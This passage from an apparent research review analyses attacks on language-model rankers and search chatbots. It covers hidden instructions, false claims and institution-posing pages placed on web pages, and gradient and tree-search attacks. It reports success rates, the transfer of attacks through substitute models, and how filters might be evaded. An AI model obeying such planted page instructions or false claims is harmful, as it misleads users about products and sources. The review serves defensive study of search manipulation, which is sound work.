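These experiments suggest that keeping a ranker's weights secret weakens gradient attacks but doesn't stop them, because text prepared on a substitute can transfer to the target. Transfer worked best when the substitute had learned from the target's own rankings or came from the same model family. It was much weaker otherwise, as with the untrained substitute for MiniLM and most of Li and colleagues' targets. Bigdeli and colleagues also cite earlier work that found limited transfer between retrievers when attackers add new passages to a collection.

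The operator can hide the model's weights but has to show users the rankings, which are enough to train a substitute. An attacker can collect them through ordinary searches without editing any pages, so a defence that reacts to page changes, like the one in Google's patent, cannot respond until the finished text appears. A daily search limit would slow the attacker only slightly. At 500 searches a day, the limit JD set for free users, collecting rankings for 6,980 user queries takes two weeks. Showing only ten results would help more, since ten results give 45 training pairs instead of 406.

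An operator can also make transfer less likely by changing the ranker. In the 2023 study, retraining the ranker on suspicious documents roughly halved the attacker's gains, even though the attacker kept adapting. Building a ranker on a popular open model makes transfer more likely, because the attacker can download a closely related model. Keeping the model's name secret helps only partly, since an attacker can prepare text on several model families at once.

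There is much less evidence for chatbots that rank a whole list. The successful trained substitutes imitated small rerankers that score one passage at a time. Jin and colleagues' shadow model was given only a handful of examples, so its poor results are little evidence of what a properly trained one could do. A substitute for a chatbot would also have to cope with the chatbot's hidden ranking prompt.

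The protection from a low transfer rate also depends on how many items the attacker is promoting. A seller with one blender may give up on a method that works 15% of the time, but a spammer who tries it on a thousand pages would succeed with about 150.

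## Attacks written without access to any ranker

Without probing a ranker or working on a substitute, a seller can publish text that seems likely to raise a product's rank. This no-contact attack needs only write access and a guess about how rankers behave, for example that language models tend to follow instructions or give more weight to official-sounding sources.

The text usually takes one of three forms. A blender seller could add an instruction telling the model to list the blender first. The seller could lie or exaggerate, for example by citing an award the blender never won. Or the seller could describe the blender truthfully but more persuasively, which many researchers regard as legitimate optimisation.

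### Tests on Bing, Perplexity and plugins

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2024) tested instructions and false claims as attacks on commercial systems. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own website, then asked Bing Copilot (Microsoft's search chatbot) and Perplexity to search that site and recommend something. Naming the site kept the fake pages out of other people's results and ensured that the chatbots would find them. Real shoppers don't search that way, so these tests don't measure whether the pages would be retrieved in an ordinary search.

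In a test with two similar invented cameras, Copilot always recommended both when there was no attack. With a hidden instruction on one camera's page, it recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, entirely because the other camera's rate fell from 100% to 40% or less. In another test, the invented cameras competed with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. A hidden instruction raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

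Explicit instructions worked best in search, though greeting Copilot by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. Matching the user's wording also helped. When the injected sentence echoed the request, the promoted camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time, and at most 9% of the time otherwise. An attacker without access to the ranker can use this method because common requests are easy to guess.

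Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, external tools that a chatbot chooses between by reading their makers' descriptions. An attack made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable one, and raised some plugins' selection rates from 0% to over 90%. Calling a news plugin the best on the internet made little difference, but accusing its rivals of serious crimes worked. They conclude that exaggerated claims can succeed without an instruction to the model. However, their printed example also tells the model to use only that plugin, so it doesn't show what effect the accusations would have had alone.

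The attack text can be on a different page from the item it promotes. An instruction on one news page to cite only a different news outlet worked on Copilot in up to 25% of searches, compared with 95% to 100% for attacks on a product's own page. In 80% of the successful news attacks, Copilot didn't mention the page that contained the instruction. A seller could therefore promote a product from an apparently unrelated page and deny involvement.

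In one test, the researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page saying that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. They then used an ordinary search to ask about the laboratory, without naming a site. Three models on Perplexity repeated the claim in all 23 answers for which they had read the page. But few other pages discuss a university laboratory, whereas a search for cameras would include far more competing pages.

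These results describe systems from early 2024, although the paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. The researchers reported the problem to the companies in March 2024. On April 11, Copilot switched to a different format for reading their pages, with thousands of characters per page instead of 400, and the same code no longer gave the same results. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. The attacks also relied on some feedback, because the researchers kept formats that they had seen succeed.

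### When every seller attacks

Nestaas and colleagues also found that attacks can put sellers in a prisoner's dilemma. They had four products compete and varied how many of the product pages contained an attack. A seller who attacked got more recommendations than one who didn't, whatever the other sellers did. But when all four attacked, they all did worse than if nobody had.

All the sellers can lose because a chatbot may recommend several products, one or none. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything after reading several attacks. The experiment covers only one round, and sellers who compete for years might learn to limit their attacks.

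### The same instruction on many rankers

Testing the same text, unchanged, on many models is a cleaner test of an attack written without access to a ranker. *The Ranking Blind Spot* tested two such texts, one that replaces the model's task and one that changes the ranking criteria. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, by Yin and colleagues, repeated and extended these tests in 2026.

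The models chose between two passages (pairwise), picked the best of four (setwise) or ranked all four (listwise). The researchers added the text to a passage that the model had not ranked first and counted a success if that passage then came first. The table gives success rates from about 4,000 trials per setting, with the text at the end of the passage. It omits the task-replacing text for listwise ranking because the original wording contained an error and Yin and colleagues had to use a different version.

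| Ranker | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new criteria | Setwise, new task | Setwise, new criteria | Listwise, new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
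| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | No valid answers |

Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, perhaps because they are better at following instructions, including ones they shouldn't follow. Exceptions included the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which followed the task-replacing text in 99.9% of pairwise trials.

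The attacks almost always failed against the two Flan-T5 models, with average success rates of about 3%. These are encoder-decoder models, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. The other models in the table read only from left to right. Yin and colleagues think this difference explains the resistance, but Flan-T5's training also differs from that of the other models. The architecture alone doesn't guarantee resistance, since monoT5 is also an encoder-decoder and its scores rose in response to injected prompts in earlier work.

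A model can also resist attacks because it ranks poorly. Attacks on Gemma-3-1B had low success rates, but the model ranked worse than plain keyword search even without an attack. Flan-T5-XL was a decent ranker, scoring 0.69 on nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.75.

Yin and colleagues also measured how the attack affected a complete search. The average nDCG@10 fell from 0.66 to 0.29, well below the 0.51 of keyword search alone. However, they put the text into every irrelevant document among the 100 candidates. An attacker would have to know which documents were irrelevant and be able to edit all of them, which Yin and colleagues call unlikely. The success rates in the table are also limited to short passages with at most three rivals. The attacks tended to work less well on longer documents, probably because the instruction made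 up a smaller share of the text, so a full-length web page should be harder to promote this way.

### Instructions and claims on newer models

Instructions do much worse in more recent tests of search chatbots. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 user queries about health, finance, law and consumer technology. A language model wrote pages promoting a particular product or service, without feedback from the target models, and these pages replaced the top search results. An attack succeeded if the target model's answer recommended the product or service.

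| Form of attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| False claim hidden in a page's code | 2.4% |
| Page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| Page posing as an institution, plus two pages citing it | 37.2% |

No attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while 31.4% succeeded on Gemini 3 Flash. When three pages agreed, the rate on Gemini 3 Flash rose to about 73%. Claims worked better than instructions, as they did in SIREN, where the attacker could probe the ranker.

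Write access can partly make up for a no-contact attacker's lack of feedback. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of the agreeing pages rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same page didn't help. Chen and colleagues assume that the search returns the attacker's pages. This is generous, since *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) found that about a fifth of attacks on documents in tenth place failed at retrieval.

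An instruction can also lower the ranking it was meant to raise. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds, including four about a lesser-known brand, and altered one of those four. Adding an instruction raised the share of answers with the brand's product in the top two from 17% to 40% on GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it from 54% to 8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Exaggerated praise and a false claim to be number one, without any instruction, raised the share to 70% on Sonnet. The share also rose to 66% on Opus, but that increase could easily be chance.

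When Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of another brand, Opus still put the product in its top two 28% of the time. The instruction was therefore worse for the brand than having one document fewer, and Opus seems to have marked down the brand's unaltered documents as well. On Sonnet, the rate was 8% with either change. The study was small, covering one product type in Korean with 50 trials per condition on these two models, but it suggests that an attacker who doesn't know which model will read the text can't tell whether an instruction will help or hurt. It also suggests that an attacker could harm a competitor by posting an instruction in a forum thread about the competitor's product.

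### How much truthful rewriting helps

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting on more than 1,900 user queries and 16,000 documents, covering shop products, video games, books and three kinds of question answering. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the documents in various styles, such as a more authoritative tone or simpler language, without any feedback from the ranker. The researchers then measured how many places earlier the ranker cited the rewritten document.

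With GPT-4o-mini as the ranker, only three of the 60 combinations of style and subject in the results improved rankings by a statistically significant amount. (The paper counts 54 combinations, but its results cover ten styles and six subjects.) The biggest gain was 0.36 places, for shop products with an added summary written for language models. This summary raised 26% of products, lowered 13% and did not move the rest. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the ranker, no style gave a significant gain, and all ten lowered the average position of shop products.

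Moving a document to the top of the ranker's input was much more effective, raising shop products 2.77 places on GPT-4o-mini without any change to the text. Sellers who want to appear in a chatbot's answer may therefore do better with ordinary search engine optimisation, which improves their position before the chatbot reads anything. Both rankers are old, though, and Nimase and colleagues found larger gains from several of the same styles on a different ranker.

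The gains also shrank as more sellers adopted the same style, and they approached zero when all of them did. This is mostly because a seller can move up a list only if another moves down, so when everyone rewrites their text, the average change in rank must be about zero. In the experiment by Nestaas and colleagues, which counted recommendations, all sellers could end up worse off because Copilot could make fewer recommendations.

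### Where optimisation becomes an attack

Puerto and colleagues call rewriting ethical because it changes only documents that the seller owns. Ownership isn't a good test, since a seller who hides an instruction in their own listing also changes only their own document. A better reason to accept truthful rewriting is that shoppers still get the same facts, perhaps in a clearer form. Practitioners of conventional search engine optimisation have long considered it good practice to match a page's wording to what people search for.

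But some of the styles that researchers call "white-hat" aren't clearly truthful. Three of the white-hat styles in C-SEO Bench add statistics, citations or quotations. A language model that sees only the product description has no obvious source for these and may make them up. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), a paper on rewriting for chatbots, warns about this risk, and its prompts forbid invented quotations, invented sources and unverifiable numbers.

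The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out that legitimate optimisation and attacks have the same mathematical objective, and proposes four tests to tell them apart. The facts and qualifications must remain true. Readers must be able to verify the statistics, reviews and references. The document must inform the user and not give the model hidden commands. The seller must disclose any commercial interest and not invent criticism of rivals.

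None of these tests involves access to the ranker, and a seller's level of access couldn't replace them. Without any access, one seller can write an honest description and another can invent an award. A seller who has the ranker's weights could use them to choose the most effective of several accurate descriptions, and that description might pass all four tests.

Google's spam policies also depend on the publisher's intent. They prohibit hidden text and count attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search as spam. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google explicitly included AI responses on May 15, 2026, as a clarification that added no new rules.

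Ordinary advertising is harder to classify. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a website that says it sells "the best and cheapest smartphones". A language model is likely to recommend it to someone who asks for that, even if the claim is false. To catch such pages, an operator would have to check their claims, and there may be no fact about which smartphones are best.

### Why secrecy and limits on probing don't help

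Hiding the weights, capping searches and delaying rank changes all withhold information that a no-contact attacker doesn't use. Google's ban on automated rank-checking may hinder large-scale probing, but it doesn't affect a seller who writes a page once and leaves it there. Much of the prompt injection on real web pages seems to be this simple, since *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases.

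A seller who doesn't know which model a shop uses can't tell whether an instruction on a product page will raise or lower the product's ranking, and running a search to find out would count as probing the ranker. But writing a page takes so little effort that many sellers may try anyway.

To stop these attacks, an operator has to control what text reaches the ranker or change how the ranker treats it. Chen and colleagues added a prompt that told models to scrutinise sources and look for injected instructions. This lowered the attacks' success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. Nestaas and colleagues warn that training a model to ignore instructions in web pages may not protect it against false claims, which contain no instructions. Chen and colleagues suggest that systems should check whether sources that agree are independent, but they haven't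 tested this.

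## Whether more access makes an attack stronger

A seller with a copy of a shop's ranker can ignore its weights and do everything that a seller without one can do, such as inventing an award or rewriting a listing in a more authoritative tone. Having the weights should therefore never make an attack weaker. But when Nimase and colleagues tried 15 methods on the same ranker, the attacks computed from its weights raised items the least, and rewrites made without any access to the ranker raised them more.

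### The argument from inclusion

Let $I$ be everything an attacker knows or can find out by probing, and let $V(I)$ be the average gain from the best attack that anyone could build from it. If $I_1$ is part of $I_2$, then

$$V(I_1) \leq V(I_2)$$

because an attacker who has $I_2$ can ignore the extra information and use any method that works with $I_1$.

Researchers who test image classifiers use this argument to catch mistakes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences that break gradient attacks, describes the black-box threat model as a "strict subset" of the white-box one. If a black-box attack does better than a gradient attack, the gradients are probably misleading. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) has a checklist for people who propose defences, which includes checking that attacks succeed less often without gradients than with them,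 and that attacks prepared on a substitute model succeed less often than white-box ones.

The check sometimes fails. *Square Attack* (2019) presents a random search that changes images without using gradients. With a budget of 10,000 probes, it beat white-box attacks on some classifiers trained to resist manipulation. In one case it brought accuracy close to zero in a single run, while the standard gradient attack struggled because the classifier's gradients were uninformative. This shows a weakness in that particular gradient attack but doesn't contradict the inequality, since an attacker with the weights could have run the same random search on a private copy.

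The inequality holds only if the better-informed attacker has everything the other attacker has. This is almost always true for an image classifier, because anyone with the weights can run it and see its answers. But a listwise ranker's answer also depends on the ranking prompt, the user query and the rival listings, so a seller can't reproduce it from the weights alone.

The inequality also compares the best possible attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks researchers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as long as it takes to find the optimal attack, but real experiments compare existing methods. Finally, the inequality assumes that both attackers have the same write access and are scored the same way. A seller who can rewrite a whole listing has more options than one who can only add 30 tokens.

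Even when all of this holds, more access may not make the best attack any stronger, though it can't make the attack weaker.

### Fifteen methods on 729 targets

Nimase and colleagues took 83 lists of seven to ten items from five datasets. Most of the items are products, but one dataset also covers news, debate articles and web pages. Each item took a turn as the target, for 729 targets in total. The researchers used the same ten shuffles of each list before and after the edit.

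Three of the methods are gradient attacks on language-model rankers (the strategic text sequence, StealthRank and Rank Anything First). The researchers ran them on the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, which was also the main ranker. Two are black-box attacks: a persuasive passage that a language model writes in one go, and the tree search that Pfrommer and colleagues adapted to product pages. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the text for both by default, so neither used a stronger model than the gradient attacks did. The other ten are the rewriting styles from C-SEO Bench, for which GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting.

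The gradient attacks used their developers' own prompts and user queries, some of which differ a lot from the deployed ones. Rank Anything First, for instance, optimises for an answer that opens a JSON list, while the deployed prompt asks for a plain numbered list. Tree search had no access to the deployed prompt either, but it tested its drafts on a ranker that was using that prompt. The one-shot passage and the rewrites were written without the prompt or any feedback.

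On the main ranker, the average normalised rank gain was 0.013 to 0.031 for the gradient attacks, 0.053 for the one-shot passage, 0.079 to 0.125 for the six best rewriting styles, and 0.179 for tree search. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.031 is about a quarter of a place, 0.125 just over one place, and 0.179 about 1.6 places. The highest possible average is about 0.5, so tree search achieved slightly more than a third of it.

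Tree search moved 24% of targets into first place. Content Improvement, the best rewriting style, which combines all the others, moved 22%. No gradient attack moved more than 10%.

The table gives the main differences in gain, with 95% confidence intervals. Nimase and colleagues normally weight each dataset equally, but they also report results with each target weighted equally.

| Comparison | Equal weight per dataset | Equal weight per target |
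|---|---|---|
| Tree search minus Content Improvement | 0.054 (0.019 to 0.096) | 0.066 (0.045 to 0.086) |
| Tree search minus one-shot passage | 0.125 (0.108 to 0.144) | 0.195 (0.175 to 0.214) |
| Content Improvement minus StealthRank | 0.094 (0.061 to 0.130) | 0.130 (0.107 to 0.153) |
| One-shot passage minus StealthRank | 0.023 (0.000 to 0.045) | 0.001 (−0.019 to 0.021) |
| One-shot passage minus Rank Anything First | 0.027 (0.014 to 0.042) | −0.024 (−0.041 to −0.007) |

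When each dataset has equal weight, tree search's lead over Content Improvement isn't statistically significant after correction, even though its interval excludes zero. The correction sets a stricter standard because some differences of this size could arise by chance among the 276 pairs of methods and variants the researchers compared. When each target has equal weight, the lead easily meets that standard.

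The order at the bottom is much less certain because it depends on how the datasets are weighted. One dataset has 399 targets and another has 30, so if each dataset has equal weight, a target in the small one counts as much as about 13 in the large one. Rank Anything First gained 0.18 on the large dataset but lowered its targets on two of the others. Its average is 0.026 (0.016 to 0.036) with equal weight per dataset and 0.097 (0.082 to 0.113) with equal weight per target. The per-target average puts it ahead of the one-shot passage. Under either weighting, it stays behind tree search and five of the six best rewriting styles.

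The 0.013 figure for the strategic text sequence is even less reliable. The attack's released code produced valid text on only one dataset, the one with 30 targets, and no attack worked well there. Tree search gained only 0.050 on the same targets, so comparing 0.013 with 0.179 greatly exaggerates the gap.

### Why the inequality survives

The gradient attacks had the weights but not the deployed prompt, while tree search had no weights but could see how the ranker ordered the items under that prompt. The argument from inclusion applies only when one attack has all the information the other has, so tree search can outperform the gradient attacks without contradicting it.

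The rewrites were also made without the prompt, so the missing prompt doesn't explain why they won too. Here the gradient attacker has everything the rewriter has, so the inequality applies. A seller with the weights of Llama-3.1-8B could ignore them and ask GPT-4o-mini for a Content Improvement rewrite. The best attack available to that seller must therefore gain at least 0.125 on these targets, about four times as much as StealthRank. The gradient attacks that Nimase and colleagues tested are poor examples of what a seller with the weights can do.

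The attacks also differed in write access, because the rewrites replace the whole description while the gradient attacks add a short text at the end. In the printed examples for a Tefal blender, StealthRank's addition ends in a garbled instruction to promote the blender, and the one from Rank Anything First praises a rival Breville model. The authoritative rewrite reads like ordinary advertising.

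A seller with the weights could probably do better than 0.125 by guessing a ranking prompt and running tree search on a private copy of the model. Nimase and colleagues didn't try this, but their transfer results suggest it might work. Text found by tree search on Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.160 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.187 on Mistral-7B, neither of which was used in the search. These tests kept the same prompt, so it is only a guess that the text would also work with a different one. If it does, the best attack without the prompt is much closer to 0.18 than to 0.03.

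Nimase and colleagues limit their main conclusion, that more access does not give stronger attacks, to attackers who don't know the deployed prompt. This fairly describes the 15 methods, but it doesn't follow that access itself is useless to an attacker.

### Keeping the method and changing the access

A comparison is more informative when it changes what the attacker knows but keeps the method fixed. GEO-BENCH contains a few such comparisons, though they were not designed to test the effect of access.

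For three of the datasets, Nimase and colleagues also tested text that Rank Anything First had optimised on a different model, Vicuna-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, this text gained only 0.013 (0.004 to 0.024). Text optimised on Llama's own weights gained about 0.057 on the same three datasets, based on the published average for each. So the right weights made the attack roughly four times as strong, even without the right prompt, although nearly all of that gain came from a single dataset.

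Tree search and the one-shot passage are also useful to compare because the same model writes both texts. Probing the ranker seems to explain most of the 0.125 difference between them, but it may not explain all of it, since the attacking model receives a list of rival products only in tree search.

StealthRank is an exception. Its released code gives Llama-3.1 input in the format meant for the older Llama-2. When Nimase and colleagues corrected the format used during optimisation, the average gain fell from about 0.05 to 0.03. The drop may be noise, but an optimiser doesn't reliably produce better text when given better information.

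Extra access can also make almost no difference, as in the 2023 comparison of black-box and white-box versions of one attack on small rerankers. This result is consistent with the inequality.

### Transfer to other rankers

Nimase and colleagues report that the order of the methods is consistent across all four language models, which suggests that the result isn't specific to Llama-3.1-8B. One exception is Mistral-7B, where Content Improvement gained 0.279 and tree search gained 0.187. Tree search had chosen its text by testing drafts on Llama, so on Mistral it no longer had the advantage of probing its target. On GPT-4o-mini, the six best rewriting styles gained only 0.05 to 0.08.

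Adding quotations raised items on every language model but lowered them by 0.10 on the study's one cross-encoder. Adding a summary written for language models raised items by 0.29 on the cross-encoder and by 0.08 to 0.15 on the language models. A seller who doesn't know which kind of ranker a shop uses therefore can't rely on one style working everywhere.

### How scoring changes the result

Differences in scoring can be larger than differences between attacks. An earlier version of GEO-BENCH reported an average gain of 0.25 for StealthRank. When Nimase and colleagues re-scored the texts from StealthRank's released code under the shared protocol, the average was 0.05. That drop of 0.20 is larger than the gap between StealthRank and tree search in the final results. On the dataset with 30 targets, StealthRank's gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

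Researchers previously scored each method with their own choice of target items, ranking prompt, input format and metric, so comparing the gains published for different attacks is nearly meaningless. Even the order of the access classes can change. In the earlier version of GEO-BENCH, the strategic text sequence averaged about 0.34 across the five datasets and the one-shot passage about 0.12. In the final version, the strategic text sequence did slightly worse than the one-shot passage on the only dataset with results for both.

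The StealthRank paper also reports the opposite order. Tang and colleagues compared their attack with tree search on Llama-3.1-8B, using lists of eight products. The target's average rank was 1.98 with StealthRank and 2.84 with tree search. On their other dataset, the ranks were 1.46 and 4.00, respectively. Yue Zhao and Xiyang Hu worked on both papers, so the difference can't be put down to a rival team running someone else's attack carelessly.

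An attack's own scores also tend to be too high. Tree search scores each draft by its average rank over two shuffles and keeps the best one, which favours drafts that happened to get lucky shuffles. By this measure it got 61% of targets to first place. When Nimase and colleagues tested the winning texts on ten new shuffles, only 78% of those targets still ranked first. Testing the final text on new shuffles takes little compute, and a study that skips this step will overstate the success of whichever attack tried the most drafts.

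### What the filters caught

A strong attack is less useful if the shop can detect it. Nimase and colleagues tested a filter that uses the language model Qwen2.5-14B to judge whether a description contains text meant to influence a ranking system. They set its threshold to flag 6% of the original descriptions. They then replaced every flagged edit with the original text, which gains nothing, and calculated the average remaining gain.

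They also combined the judge with a keyword filter, which flags 24 words and 54 phrases such as "best" and "top choice". Together, the two flagged about 10% of the originals.

| Attack | No filter | Judge | Judge and keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, text written by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, text written by Qwen2.5-14B | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
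| Added quotations | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Authoritative style | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Summary for language models | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| One-shot passage | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

The judge removed most of the gain from added quotations but hardly any from Content Improvement. The keyword filter removed most of the gain from Content Improvement, because 74% of those texts contain a listed word or phrase, but hardly any from added quotations. Tree search kept the most gain when both filters were applied.

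The judge also weakened tree search much less when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the text. The judge is the same model, so it may be lenient towards its own writing. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns about this circularity and recommends using different model families to write and to judge. Nimase and colleagues didn't repeat the test with another judge, so the figure of 0.136 may underestimate what filters can do.

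A perplexity filter would mostly catch the attacks that hardly work. StealthRank made descriptions 3 to 5.5 times as unpredictable as the originals, depending on the dataset. Most descriptions with tree-search text were more predictable than the originals.

The filters are also hard to calibrate. If an operator sets the judge's threshold using four of the datasets and applies it to the one with 30 targets, the judge flags 43% of the genuine descriptions. The keyword filter flags 20% of the originals in the dataset that includes news and web pages, because words like "first" and "must" are common in ordinary prose. A shop that moves into a new product category could penalize many honest sellers.

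None of the attackers tried to get past the judge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes tests against attackers who don't adapt to the defence as "of very limited utility". A seller could run drafts through a similar judge and publish one that it doesn't flag, so real filters might do worse than these results suggest. A later benchmark, *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), covers defences against rewrites that spread misinformation. In its tests, existing safeguards were largely ineffective, but a lightweight defence substantially reduced the attackers' success with little loss of usefulness.

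### Small rankers, short lists and no retrieval

The four language models in GEO-BENCH are small and several generations old. Newer models may respond differently, especially to text that contains instructions, which some recent Claude models penalise. *E-GEO* (2025), a benchmark for online shops, uses newer rankers such as GPT-5 and measures both how far listings move in the ranking and how often they get flagged. But OpenAI hasn't released GPT-5's weights, so outside researchers can't run a gradient attack on it and have to use open models to compare access levels.

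The lists have at most ten items, and many of the descriptions are short. The researchers cut the descriptions in one dataset to 200 characters and left out a set of long product pages because it needed too much memory. A short addition makes up a large part of a 200-character listing, so the same text might have less effect on a full web page. Xing and colleagues say their tests of Rank Anything First were also limited, because they used a simplified ranking pipeline without the defences that a commercial system may have.

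GEO-BENCH also has no retrieval stage. An item's chance of being recommended is

$$\Pr(\text{recommended}) = \Pr(\text{retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{recommended} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

and GEO-BENCH measures only the effect of an edit on the last factor. Suppose an edit doubles a retrieved blender's chance of a recommendation from 10% to 20%, but lowers its chance of retrieval from 60% to 25%. The blender's overall chance falls from 6% to 5%.

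*SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a full search system and about 171,000 web documents. It used most of the same rewriting styles, plus a method that learns its rules from a search engine's behaviour. On average, rewriting a page's main text made the page 9% less likely to reach the top 20 in retrieval, 16% less likely to stay in the top ten after reranking, and 6% less likely to be cited in the answer. Shopping was the only subject where every method reduced citations.

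The 16% is partly a result of Kim and colleagues choosing only documents that were already in the top ten. An edit could push a document out but couldn't bring one in, so even harmless edits would have caused some losses. The retrieval figure also depends on the retriever. They mainly used keyword search, which ranks a document lower when a rewrite replaces the words people search for. With an embedding retriever, the average loss was only 2%.

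Gradient attacks and tree search were not tested, so it is unknown whether a retrieval stage would change the order of the access classes. Rewrites might be at a disadvantage because they change more of the page than short additions do.

### The missing test

Nimase and colleagues never gave a gradient attack the deployed prompt, which is a larger problem for judging whether more access makes an attack stronger. The table shows which combinations they tested on the main ranker.

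| Method | With the deployed prompt, or feedback from it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks | Not tested | 0.013 to 0.031 |
| Tree search | 0.179 | Not tested |

The two results come from different methods and different information about the prompt, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. The decisive test would be to rerun the gradient attacks with the deployed prompt and user query, on the same targets and with the same scoring. Running tree search with a guessed prompt would cover the remaining combination. The original gradient attacks took about 840 hours of GPU time and tree search about 300, so many university groups could afford these runs.

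The closest evidence comes from the StealthRank paper, where the prompt wasn't secret and the gradient attack beat tree search. This evidence is weak, because Nimase and colleagues found that the evaluation script alone can change a method's measured gain fivefold.

If the gradient attacks overtake tree search once they have the prompt, a secret prompt protects an operator who builds on an open model, at least against these attacks. If they still gain only about 0.03, the prompt wasn't the obstacle, and these methods are bad at using the weights. That result wouldn't show that the weights are useless, because another method might use them better. For example, an attacker could start from the best text that tree search finds and use gradients to improve it, keeping only changes that improve the ranking.

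## What access attackers have, and what they do with it, in deployed systems

Researchers can choose the attacker's access in a laboratory, but the operator of a deployed ranker decides what to publish, what to hide and who may add text. Search engines, shops and employers make these choices very differently, so the same attacker can know a lot about one system and almost nothing about another.

### How often outsiders can reach a model

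In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see and change in their systems. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could send inputs to the model and see its outputs. A quarter (25.1%) reported giving outsiders no access. Another quarter skipped at least one of the relevant questions, so both shares would be higher among those who answered them all.

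Grosse and colleagues then worked out which attacks these arrangements would allow. An outsider could attack the running model using its weights in 4.1% of cases and without them in 34.6%, about eight times as often.

Systems tended to allow outsiders either few or no probes, or an unlimited number. Outsiders could send no probes in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in 15.6%, and unlimited probes in roughly another 15.6%. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet 8 of the 11 published black-box attacks on classifiers in the comparison needed that many. Newer attacks on language-model rankers can need fewer probes. The SIREN trials used at most 20 rounds each, which could fit within some limits that would have stopped the older attacks.

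These figures are only a rough guide to rankers, because the survey predates most AI search and counts a model with ten users the same as one with a billion. It also covers all kinds of AI. A ranker exists to show people an order, so outsiders can see at least some of its output far more often than they can see that of, say, a factory fault detector.

The 4.1% may also understate what attackers know about the weights. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) said they fine-tuned models from third parties. If the original model is public, an attacker can download a model closely related to the deployed one, even though the company has published nothing.

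### Five settings

The table matches common settings to the access classes. The last column gives the usual case, and each setting has exceptions.

| Setting | Who can write text | What stays hidden | Feedback for outsiders | Usual class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and AI assistants | Anyone who can publish a page or a post | Weights, ranking prompt, the searches an assistant runs | Answers and cited pages | Black-box, with slow probes |
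| Marketplaces | Sellers, and customers through reviews | Weights, ranking prompt, clicks and most sales data | Position of a listing, the seller's own sales | Black-box, with slow probes |
| Company document search on open models | Employees, and outsiders whose text the company stores | Ranking prompt, most documents, any fine-tuning | Answers for employees, nothing for outsiders | Grey-box or white-box for employees, substitute or no-contact for outsiders |
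| Recommenders with published code | Anyone who posts | Usually the trained weights, and each reader's history | Views, likes and replies | Grey-box |
| Automated screening | Applicants and authors | Nearly everything | One decision, often weeks later | No-contact |

### Web search and AI assistants

Anyone can put up a web page, and attackers can often also post on the sites that AI assistants cite most. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms and collected 17,211 citations. On each platform, the 20 most-cited websites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of the citations. Many of these sites let the public post. Baidu's assistant Wenxin, for example, took a fifth of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's own self-publishing platform. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms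 linked to frequently cited sites, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them.

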